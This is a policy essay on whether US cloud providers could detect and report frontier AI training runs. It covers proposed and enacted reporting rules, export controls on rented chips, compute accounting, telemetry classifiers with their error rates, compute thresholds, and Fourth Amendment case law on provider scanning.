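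The reporting covered only foreign customers, so OpenAI could have trained a model of any size on Microsoft's machines without triggering a report. That is a large gap for anyone who wants oversight of frontier AI in general, because many of the companies that train frontier models are American.

To find out which customers were foreign, a provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would then have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, meaning people who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome to check.

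The proposal defined the models less clearly. A model would count if it met certain technical conditions and could assist malicious activity online, which BIS took to include disinformation as well as hacking. Commerce would publish the conditions later and update them as the technology changed. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model. This seems right, because a capable general-purpose model can write a convincing scam email whether or not its developer meant it to.

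At a minimum, a report would have had to give the customer's identifying details and state that the training run existed. BIS asked the public what else to require.

### How hard would a provider have had to look?

Under BIS's proposed rule, a provider would have had to report when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction, and most of that knowledge would have come from its dealings with the customer. *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, a summary of the proposal, repeats Commerce's example of a foreign corporation that signs an agreement to train a large model on a US provider's machines. BIS didn't tell providers, in its explanation of the reporting duty, to inspect customers' jobs, analyze telemetry or add up operations.

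A provider might also have had to report a contract before the customer used any chips. According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*, a transaction would qualify if it "results or could result in" the training of a covered model, and so would a later change in the arrangements.

BIS defined "knowledge" much more broadly than the US law on CSAM, which requires actual knowledge. It borrowed the definition from export law, where knowledge includes "reason to know" and awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

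Under the proposed rule, BIS would have treated a failure to report as a violation, with civil or criminal penalties, whenever the provider knew "or should know" of the transaction. For example, if a foreign company rented 40,000 H100s for three months and described the work only as "research", it would have been risky for the provider to say that nobody on its staff had worked out what the chips were for if its sales team had guessed and decided not to ask. But if the same customer had spread its work across several accounts under different names, the provider might have had no reason to suspect anything, and BIS didn't propose that it search for such patterns.

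So the proposal didn't require scanning, but according to the same summary, providers would have needed procedures for identifying reportable transactions. A compliance officer could have done much of that by reading contracts and questioning customers. BIS also asked which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model. If it had chosen a flag based on the number of chips used and the hours they ran, providers would in practice have had to calculate those totals for their foreign customers.

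The proposal would also let providers apply for an exemption from the customer-identification rules if they had an approved program to detect and mitigate malicious activity, according to Access Partnership's *US Department of Commerce issues Proposed Rulemaking on Cybersecurity and AI*. Exempt providers would still have to file the AI reports, and the proposal didn't describe the abuse-detection programs as a way to find AI training.

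### Objections to the proposal

The industry had made much of its case against customer identification before AI entered the discussion. In September 2021, Commerce asked for comments on that year's order and received 21, which BIS summarized in the proposal. Most commenters expected the rules to be a burden, and several wanted freedom to focus on riskier customers. Some said skilled hackers would get past identity checks. Others feared foreign customers would move to foreign providers if Commerce used its power to restrict accounts. Commenters also disagreed about whether the rules should cover companies that sell finished software or managed platforms, as well as those that sell raw infrastructure.

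Some of these objections are weaker for AI training, and one is stronger. A hacker can rent one small machine with a stolen card and abandon it the next day, but a company that wants tens of thousands of chips has to negotiate for them, which makes a false name harder to sustain. The cost of checking such a customer is also tiny compared with its bill. The worry about losing business is stronger, because any provider that didn't have to report a foreign developer with that much money to spend would welcome it.

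The privacy objection is more specific to AI. Lu argues that the draft went further than other compute rules because it depended on what a model could do, without specifying who would determine that or how. To judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, a provider might have to examine training data or other material it has promised not to read. Commerce could have avoided this by publishing a purely numerical test, and BIS suggested that the technical conditions might include a threshold for computing power. Whether the rule intruded on content therefore depended on criteria Commerce had not yet written. The section "Would required detection of training survive US constitutional challenge?" covers the legal side of Lu's argument.

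### The revocation, and what it left behind

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, removing the instruction to collect reports on AI training. The revocation didn't affect the 2021 order, which Trump had signed in his first term, so Commerce could still complete the customer-identification half of the proposal.

Nearly three years after publication, there is no sign that the proposed rule has been made final, so it binds nobody. As a precedent, it shows that one administration thought such a reporting duty workable and drafted most of it. No provider has had to comply with it, so there is no record of how many reports it would have produced or how many would have been wrong.

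### California's rules for computing clusters

California came closer to making providers ask about training. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, in August 2024. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a computing cluster above roughly the size in Biden's order. If a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill (more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of more than $100 million), the operator would have had to:

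- record who the customer was, how it paid and its business purpose
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale
- log the customer's IP addresses and times of access
- keep records of its compliance for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's models promptly

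The bill's requirement covered American customers as well as foreign ones. It also gave operators a limited duty to investigate, because they couldn't comply by waiting until they happened to learn of a training run. But an operator could make the assessment by questioning the customer and comparing the answers with what the customer had ordered. The bill didn't require operators to read code or data, or to send the state routine reports.

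Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether the cluster rules were a good idea. California's later AI safety law did not include them.

### Export controls and rented chips

For years, US export law hardly applied to cloud computing. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could often rent one in a third country.

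Commerce began to narrow this opening on May 13, 2025, with BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It warned that companies may need a license if they know that chips will be used to train AI models for parties headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning covered firms selling chips to foreign cloud providers, providers using chips they already had for such training, and any "U.S. person" who supported the training, which could include an American cloud company's staff.

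BIS added that exporters and others who transfer chips "may not self-blind to avoid license requirements". Its 2024 proposal took the same position on deliberate ignorance. A company must follow up on warning signs it encounters, but it does not have to scan everyone.

Commerce listed eleven such signs in separate guidance, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy, gives examples. The customer may not have bought advanced chips before October 2022, when the US first restricted them, or may be evasive about its parent company. Its address may resemble one on a list of restricted parties, or it may have no evident need for so many chips. Only the last sign concerns the computing itself, and a salesperson could notice all four without looking at a machine.

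The rule that BIS issued in November 2026, which took effect on November 19, goes much further. According to BIS, it is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. The customer no longer needs to have any connection with weapons or intelligence for the license requirement to apply.

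"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the limit. At the 34% utilization that Heim and colleagues assumed, those chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, one fiftieth of the threshold in Biden's order. The export rule therefore covers customers with far too few chips to train a frontier model in that time.

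The rule also measures capacity, so the provider doesn't have to work out what the customer is doing. According to a passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule was meant to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. But a Chinese retailer that uses 1,000 rented H100s to answer shoppers' questions exceeds the limit, as does a laboratory training a model. The rule is therefore much easier to apply than one based on training, but it covers a lot of ordinary business.

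A data center has to know who its customers are and how much it rents to them. Johnson quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. According to Morrison Foerster, operators must count linked data centers together if they share work as a single system. They must also keep monitoring how the chips are used after they arrive, because a later change in use can require a separate license. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The government learns about these customers from license applications, so the rule produces some of the information that a reporting duty would, but only about one group of countries.

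BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change. Morrison Foerster also says that some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. The licenses apply to chips that someone exports or moves between uses abroad, so the rule seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents machines inside the United States.

### Laws that make the developer report

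Other governments have mostly asked the company that trains the model to report. The EU's AI Act places this duty on the "provider", which in the Act means the model's developer, and places no matching duty on whoever rents out the chips.

| Law | Size of model | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed high-impact above 10²⁵ operations | That a model has passed the threshold, or will | Two weeks |
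| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

Of these duties, only the EU's requires developers to declare that a model of a certain size exists. The two weeks start when the developer knows the model will cross the threshold, so the European Commission may hear about a training run before it finishes. The two states' incident reports cover things that go wrong, so a large training run that goes smoothly doesn't require one.

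Developers know what they are training, so when they report it themselves, nobody has to infer it from power readings or bills, and the cloud provider can keep its promises to customers. But like all self-reporting, these reports are hard to verify, because none of the laws gives regulators a figure from the data center to compare with the developer's.

### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to give the Commerce Department firmer authority over rented chips. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend export controls to remote access.

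On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow cloud providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. They probably lack that clarity because the Stored Communications Act limits when they can volunteer customer records.

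If providers need a new law before they can safely report a suspicion about one customer, their existing abuse scanning doesn't give them a general right to report training runs. The bill would partly fill that gap by covering suspected misuse. A provider could still stay silent if it noticed nothing or wanted to keep a valuable customer.

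## Can a provider tell that a customer is training a frontier model?

To report a frontier training run, a provider would have to estimate how many operations a customer had used and work out whether they were used for training. Neither task requires opening the customer's files. The estimate is mostly arithmetic with numbers already on the customer's bill. Recognizing training is harder, because the provider has to infer it from signs such as power draw and network traffic.

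### Counting operations from the bill

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used. Suppose a customer rents H100 chips for 90 days, and the provider wants to know how many chips it would take to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked executive order. Nvidia rates the H100 at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the calculation assumes they average 34% of that speed.

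- **Average speed of one chip:** 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 ≈ 3.36 × 10¹⁴ operations per second
- **Length of the rental:** 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7,776,000 seconds
- **Work done by one chip:** 3.36 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.61 × 10²¹ operations
- **Chips needed:** 10²⁶ ÷ (2.61 × 10²¹) ≈ 38,000

Heim and colleagues' estimate of about 60,000 chips is higher because it implies a slower chip. At Nvidia's rated speed, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A provider that used 60,000 chips as a cut-off would miss a customer with 45,000, even though that customer could comfortably pass the threshold.

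The bill gives the number of chips and the hours, so the main uncertainty is how much of the chips' computing capacity was used. Heim and colleagues call the calculation above a "theoretical" estimate because it assumes a value for this utilization. An "empirical" estimate replaces the assumption with measurements, such as how busy each chip's cores were or how much data moved in and out of its memory. Power draw can help if the provider has no better data, but it doesn't rise in strict proportion to the work done.

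The number of chips a customer needs also depends on the type of arithmetic it uses. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a customer that trained mostly in 8-bit could need only about half as many chips. Even a good-faith estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. That is accurate enough to pick out the few customers worth asking about, but not to accuse any of them of breaking a rule.

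A provider would also have to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, since a customer can use fewer chips for longer. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁶ operations take about 83 million chip-hours, whether the customer spreads them over three months or nine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 possible oversight methods, describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to keep this total and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. Ansari groups the proposal with customer identity checks, which he rates as feasible in the near term but not yet ready to use, and he sees coordination between providers as the main obstacle.

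### Why the total is only an upper limit

No single job can use more operations than all of a customer's jobs together. Heim and colleagues therefore treat the customer's total as an upper bound on any one training run, even when the provider doesn't know what the machines were doing. If a customer used 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, it can't have trained a model that required 10²⁶ operations on that provider's chips in that year.

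A total above the threshold proves much less. Suppose an AI company uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, divided like this:

| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Failed runs and experiments | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Answering users' questions | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

The largest run is below 10²⁶, so a provider that reported the total as one training run would be wrong. But if the rule counts failed runs and experiments toward the model they helped produce, the model's total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* says it is unresolved which activities to count. A provider can't settle this from a bill, and would need both a clear rule and the developer's own breakdown.

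The upper limit also depends on the assumed utilization. A limit based on 34% utilization is a good estimate, but a customer with unusually efficient software could exceed it. A strict limit would assume that every chip runs at full speed all the time, so that 13,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Nobody trains that efficiently, but a provider that wanted to be certain of missing nothing would have to include customers with a third as many chips as the realistic estimate suggests.

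### What training looks like from outside

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a customer is running. For AI, the main distinction is between training a model and inference, which means using a finished model. Heim and colleagues also separate out early design experiments and "enhancement", in which a developer refines a trained model with further, usually smaller, rounds of training.

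Size is the simplest clue. A customer that asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on one fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. Heim and colleagues also expected the chips in such a run to stay busy at a fairly constant level and exchange data with one another in regular patterns, while little data passes between the cluster and the internet. A chatbot service would normally look different, because its load follows its users' habits and it has to send them answers.

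Some of these differences come from how training works. To answer a question, a model passes data through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore needs about three times as many operations as inference for the same amount of text. In each training step, the chips must also share their results before the next step can begin. Power use rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, roughly once a second.

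Kimpson and colleagues look for the rhythm of training steps in a data center's electricity supply. This rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheating chip or a congested cable can slow the whole run for hours. They therefore borrowed a method from sonar that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of simulated runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only two power readings a second.

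Ansari complained in April that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues supplied one in October, but it comes from a mathematical model of a data center, not a real one. Their method detects a repeating cycle rather than training itself, so other jobs with a similar cycle also trigger it.

Heim and colleagues cite earlier classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from MIT. They doubt that the figure would hold in a commercial cloud, because researchers had mostly generated such data by running the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware and with more standardized software than real customers use. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

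### A process for checking large customers

A classifier is only one part of the process Heim and colleagues recommend. Most of the work is deciding whom to check and what to ask them.

1. **Identify suitable hardware.** The provider lists the configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. The list should be short, and customers who use nothing on it need no further attention.
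2. **Learn what known jobs look like.** The provider runs or simulates different jobs on those configurations, records the telemetry, and uses it to set thresholds or train a classifier.
3. **Verify the customer.** Anyone who wants the listed hardware has to show who they are.
4. **Collect a declaration.** The customer states what it will use the machines for, or describes each sufficiently large job.
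5. **Compare the declaration with the telemetry.** Software classifies the job automatically and checks whether the result fits what the customer said.
6. **Follow up doubts.** Where the classifier isn't confident, people investigate.

The provider can check the declaration against the developer's bill. Suppose a developer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days and declares that it is training a model with one trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives a standard approximation of six operations per weight for each token, counting only the weights the model uses on that token. If the model uses all its weights on every token, the declared run would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. From the bill, the provider would estimate about 1.05 × 10²⁶, and experiments and failed runs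 could easily explain the gap.

If the same customer had said it was running a chatbot, the provider would expect a lot of internet traffic. Weeks of steady computation with almost no internet traffic would be a good reason to ask the customer again what it is running.

Heim and colleagues say little about what the follow-up should involve. A provider can question the customer, reread the contract and look at more telemetry, but it ordinarily can't inspect the customer's code to check the answers, so some cases would remain unresolved.

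Often, though, the provider won't need a classifier to suspect frontier training. When a well-known AI company negotiates for tens of thousands of chips, the sales team has a good idea of what they are for. Telemetry is more useful for checking how large the run was, and for noticing an unfamiliar customer whose explanation doesn't match its usage.

### A test on real chips

The most detailed test of classification here is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop graphics chip to the H100 and the newer B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines.

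Once a second, they read nine signals that Nvidia's standard monitoring software provides:

- how busy the chip is
- how busy its memory is
- how much memory is in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the speed of the processor's clock
- the speed of the memory's clock
- data sent over the chip's connection to the rest of the computer
- data received over that connection

All nine are telemetry and contain none of the customer's code, training data or weights. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the job, whereas a more detailed profiling tool adds at least 1,200% to a job's running time, which no paying customer would tolerate.

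Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 measurements for each, such as the average power draw and whether it rose and fell in a regular cycle. They then trained a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that each classify a window by applying a series of tests to its measurements. The trees' combined output is a probability that the chip is training a model. To keep the evaluation fair, they tested the forest only on runs that hadn't been used to train it.

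| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows labeled correctly | 98.2% |
| Recall | Share of training windows recognized as training | 98.9% |
| False-positive rate | Share of other windows wrongly labeled as training | 3.06% |

The patterns over time seem essential for telling training from other work. In a separate check on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of jobs that weren't training and compared how much calculation each did per byte fetched from memory. About 35% fell within the range typical of training, so a provider that relied on a simple rule about how hard the chips were calculating would mistake a lot of inference for training.

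These are good results for signals that are so easy to collect. The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware, with more than 99% accuracy on the ninth chip model after learning from the other eight. But no run used more than eight chips, all in one machine, while a frontier run uses thousands of machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. Their classifier did detect at least 99.6% of the training that used several chips, so the expectation is reasonable, but they haven't tested it across machines.

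They also used only Nvidia chips. Google has its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium, so two of the largest providers would need new data for much of their own hardware. The collection of jobs also left out some workloads, including services that answer many users at once. This is a serious omission, because a provider would most need to tell large inference services apart from training.

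Finally, the test assumes that the customer can't tamper with the readings. That is plausible if the provider controls the software underneath the customer's machine. The provider doesn't control that software on a bare-metal rental, so it might have to rely on power and network measurements taken from outside the machine.

### What happens when few customers are training

Whether a 3% false-positive rate is low enough depends on how many customers the provider checks and how few of them are training frontier models. If very few are, false alarms can outnumber real detections, as they did in Amazon's search for CSAM in its training data, which produced about 250 false alarms for every real find.

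Suppose a provider has 50 customers that are training models and 10,000 that aren't. If the classifier's rates for 30-second windows also applied to whole customers, it would flag about 49 of the 50 (98.9%) and 306 of the 10,000 (3.06%). Only about one in seven of the 355 flagged customers would be training a model.

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of the windows their classifier labeled as training really were training. The share is lower in the imaginary cloud because training is much rarer there. Their figures imply that a little over half of their test windows were training, compared with one customer in 200 in the imaginary cloud. With the same error rates, the classifier would wrongly flag far more customers for each one it correctly flagged.

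A provider can remove most of those customers before it classifies anything, because their bills show that they are too small to be training a frontier model. The table keeps all 50 training customers and changes only the number of other customers that the provider checks.

| Other customers checked | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49 | 306 | About 14% |
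| 1,000 | 49 | 31 | About 60% |
| 100 | 49 | 3 | About 94% |

With 100 other customers left, a compliance team could investigate every flag by hand, which is why Heim and colleagues begin with the hardware and not the classifier. The size filter is also necessary because the classifier recognizes training of any size, so it would correctly flag a graduate student's small language model. In practice, most of the 50 training customers would be nowhere near the frontier, and the provider would have to use compute accounting to find the few that were close.

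The last row of the table is probably too optimistic. Customers that pass a size filter run big, steady jobs on AI chips, so they resemble frontier developers more than the average customer does, and the classifier may be wrong about them more often. Quite a few of them may not be frontier developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the leading AI developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

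Because the random forest produces a probability, a provider can also change the cut-off, for example by flagging only jobs that score above 95% instead of 50%. The higher cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to choose a lower cut-off than a provider that doesn't want to bother its customers. Providers might also prefer a lower cut-off if a law made them responsible for missed runs.

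### From 30 seconds to a whole customer

The example treated each customer as a single 30-second window. In practice, each chip a customer uses produces a new window every 30 seconds, or 259,200 over 90 days. The result depends heavily on how the provider combines these windows.

If errors were random, with a 3.06% chance in each window, a single innocent chip would have about a 98% chance of looking like training at least once within an hour. A provider that flagged customers as soon as any window looked like training would therefore flag almost everybody. Under the same assumption, a provider that flagged only customers for whom most windows in an hour looked like training would almost never flag an innocent customer, and real training would still be easy to recognize.

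But the errors are unlikely to be random. A scientific simulation that resembles training will probably still resemble it five minutes later. If the 3% of errors came entirely from 3% of customers whose jobs always look like training, watching for longer wouldn't clear any of them. So the true rate for customers could be much higher or much lower than 3.06%, and the only way to find out is to test the whole procedure on real customers for weeks.

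In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, longer observation made it easier to detect runs that an operator was trying to hide. The hardest to detect escaped notice in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a day, the method caught at least 87% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run instead of 1% per observation. A provider can't infer its own error rate from these simulated figures, but they suggest that it should judge a customer on days of data rather than on one suspicious half-minute.

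A customer that disguises its training is harder to catch. Rahman and Tajdari found that detection fell to between 43% and 87% against the most difficult disguises their classifier hadn't seen. A customer might also split a run across several providers, but Seferis and Fist think providers could probably detect this if they verified their customers and shared reports about large jobs.

### Does 10²⁶ operations still identify a frontier model?

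Detection is useful only if the provider is looking for the right thing. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that the number of operations used in training is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. They present it as a first filter, which regulators should update and combine with other measures.

The filter has become less reliable since then. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Under the threshold in Biden's order, a provider would not have had to report those runs even if it had measured them perfectly. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better algorithms, though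 he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

He also wrote that public estimates of how much computing these models used have typically been too high. If so, that is a reason to ask providers, whose billing records should let them make more accurate estimates than outsiders relying on press releases.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models. A customer can reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, with about 3,800 H100s in 90 days. But many more customers can rent 3,800 chips than 38,000, so the provider would have more customers to check and more false alarms. The number of such customers also grows every year as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI concludes that any fixed threshold will cover a large number of models unless it is raised over time.

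These two problems call for opposite changes to the threshold. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues' recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations, which would keep the number of regulated models manageable but would also have left most of the 2026 Claude models below it. No single threshold avoids both problems, at least while some developers can reach the frontier with far fewer operations than others.

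Developers also now get large improvements from training after the main run, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with o1-high, a counterpart that had extra training in reasoning and reasoned for longer before answering. With a small amount of additional computing, the score rose from 48% to 77% on a test of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. A provider that watched only for enormous runs could easily miss the stage at which a model became dangerous.

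Reinforcement learning may also be harder to classify. The model has to generate attempts, which is inference, before it can learn from them, so the telemetry should show a mixture of inference and training. Rahman and Tajdari list supervised training, two kinds of training spread over several chips, and fine-tuning among their ordinary training runs, but no reinforcement learning. Their 98.9% recall is therefore little evidence of how well their method would detect reinforcement learning, which now matters a great deal.

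Checking a customer's identity avoids some of these difficulties. According to a game-theoretic analysis by RAND, an American research organization, cited by Ansari, know-your-customer checks depend on information about who the user is and what it intends, rather than on a threshold number of operations. A provider that knows its customer is a leading AI developer can ask about a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations just as easily as one of 10²⁶. But a newcomer that nobody recognizes as a frontier developer would attract no special attention.

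Cloud providers never had to file the reports that Biden's order called for, so Ansari is too confident when he writes that the order showed such reporting to be operationally feasible. He does acknowledge that nobody had tested how accurate the reporting would be against customers determined to avoid it.

### Developers with their own data centers

A cloud provider can only monitor the machines it rents out. Ansari calls this the main limitation of billing records, which cover only one provider's business and leave out computers that a developer owns. Under a rule for cloud customers, no provider would report Google or other developers that train models in their own data centers.

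Heim and colleagues want to close this gap by treating a company that supplies its own computing power as a provider, so that it couldn't escape the rules by calling the work internal. The law could require this, but the company would then be checking itself.

For such cases, Kimpson and colleagues propose a power meter outside the operator's control, for instance clamped around the cable that supplies the building. An outside body would have to install and read it. The method does not depend on a cloud contract, so it would work equally well on a rented cluster and on a developer's own.

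*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers agreements between governments, where the operator may be a state with a strong incentive to cheat. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify jobs from power use in those conditions. Their alternative is for the operator to keep a register of what its chips have done and prove enough of the entries to show that a forbidden training run could not fit into the remaining hours.

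A data center with 50,000 H100s has 108 million chip-hours available in 90 days. At 34% utilization, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 83 million of them. If the operator can prove that slightly more than 25 million chip-hours, less than a quarter of the total, went to something else, the remaining hours are too few to have completed the run in that period. An inspector would want a larger margin in case the chips ran at higher utilization than assumed or another data center contributed.

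Declared jobs are difficult to verify. An inspector could rerun a sample of them on computers that both sides trust, but Scher and Thiergart consider such computers hard to arrange. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry questions and answers, but not the huge volumes of data that chips exchange in a large training run. Nobody would then need to infer from telemetry whether the chips were part of such a run, but an inspector would have to enter the building to check that the links between groups were slow.

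## Would required detection of training survive US constitutional challenge?

A US law that made cloud providers report large training runs from their billing records would probably survive a constitutional challenge, but one that made them read customers' code or training data without a warrant probably would not. No court has ruled on either kind of law, so these predictions rest mostly on criminal cases about CSAM and phone records.

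The main obstacle is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict private companies, so Google can check every photo in its consumer storage without a warrant. But officials can't avoid the amendment by getting a company to search for them, so the outcome depends largely on whether courts treat a required scan as the company's search or the government's.

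### When is a company acting for the government?

The Supreme Court has never set out a complete test, so the regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, have written their own. Lu sorts them into three groups:

| Circuits | What the court asks |
|---|---|
| Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh | Did the government know about the search and go along with it? Did the company intend to help the government or to serve its own ends? |
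| First | How far did the government instigate, join or control the search? Whose interests did the company mainly want to serve? |
| Sixth and Eighth | Did the company perform a public function, did the government compel the search, or did the two cooperate? One "yes" is enough. |

Lu complains that these tests depend heavily on the company's motives, which are often mixed. A company may scan its service both to protect its reputation and to help the police. Motive matters much less if a statute orders the search, and in the Sixth and Eighth Circuits compulsion alone satisfies the test.

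Government encouragement can also be enough to bring a private search under the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required drug and alcohol tests for railroad workers after serious accidents and allowed railroads to test workers in other situations, such as after certain safety violations. The government argued that the optional tests were private.

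The Court disagreed because regulators had done much more than allow the testing. Their rules overrode state laws and union contracts that might have prevented it, and barred railroads from bargaining away their power to test. A worker who refused a test had to be taken off duty. The government had also made clear that it wanted to see the results.

A "voluntary" program for finding training runs could fail in the same way if Congress canceled providers' privacy promises and gave officials a right to the findings. A law that merely let providers report what they had noticed would be much less like *Skinner*.

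### Who is searching when a company scans for CSAM?

The first major appeals ruling on CSAM scanning concerned NCMEC, the organization that receives the reports. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's hash filter had flagged one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was part of the government, or at least its agent, because Congress had given it special powers and duties. NCMEC had also looked at more than AOL had, so the Fourth Amendment applied.

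The outcome has been different for companies. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google's software matched two files in a Gmail account to known CSAM, and a Kentucky detective later opened them. The defendant argued that Google was the government's agent because federal law made it report CSAM. Google had chosen to do the hash matching, and according to Lu, the Sixth Circuit rejected the argument because a duty to report known material is different from a law that compels or encourages a company to search for it.

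*United States v. Bebris* (2021) shows that a court may require little evidence of a private motive. Facebook had used PhotoDNA to detect CSAM in a user's private messages. The Seventh Circuit accepted the company's statement that it had an "independent business purpose" for monitoring its platform, although Lu calls the statement conclusory. The court also relied on Microsoft's explanation that such material could badly damage its reputation.

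Both rulings depend on providers having no duty to search. They are good authority for a law that requires providers to report training runs they know about, but not for one that requires them to look for such runs. *Miller*'s reasoning suggests that a duty to search would make the provider an agent of the government.

### May the police open a file that no employee viewed?

Even when a company searches for its own reasons, officials may need a warrant to go further than the company did, because the private search doctrine only lets them repeat the company's search without one.

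Two Supreme Court cases show how far the government may go without a warrant after a private search. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a shipment of films was delivered to the wrong company, whose employees read the explicit labels on the boxes. FBI agents then watched the films, which went further than the private search and required a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), freight company employees opened a damaged package and found white powder. A federal agent could reopen it without a warrant because there was a "virtual certainty" that he would learn nothing else of significance.

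A hash match doesn't fit clearly into either of these two cases, because someone at the company once looked at an identical or similar picture, but perhaps nobody has looked at the copy in the suspect's account. The circuits that have decided the question are evenly divided.

| Circuit | Case | Company | Did the police need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | *Reddick* (2018) | Microsoft | No |
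| Sixth | *Miller* (2020) | Google | No |
| Eleventh | *Brillhart* (2026) | Google | No |
| Ninth | *Wilson* (2021) | Google | Yes |
| Second | *Maher* (2024) | Google | Yes |
| Fourth | *Lowers* (2026) | Google | Yes |

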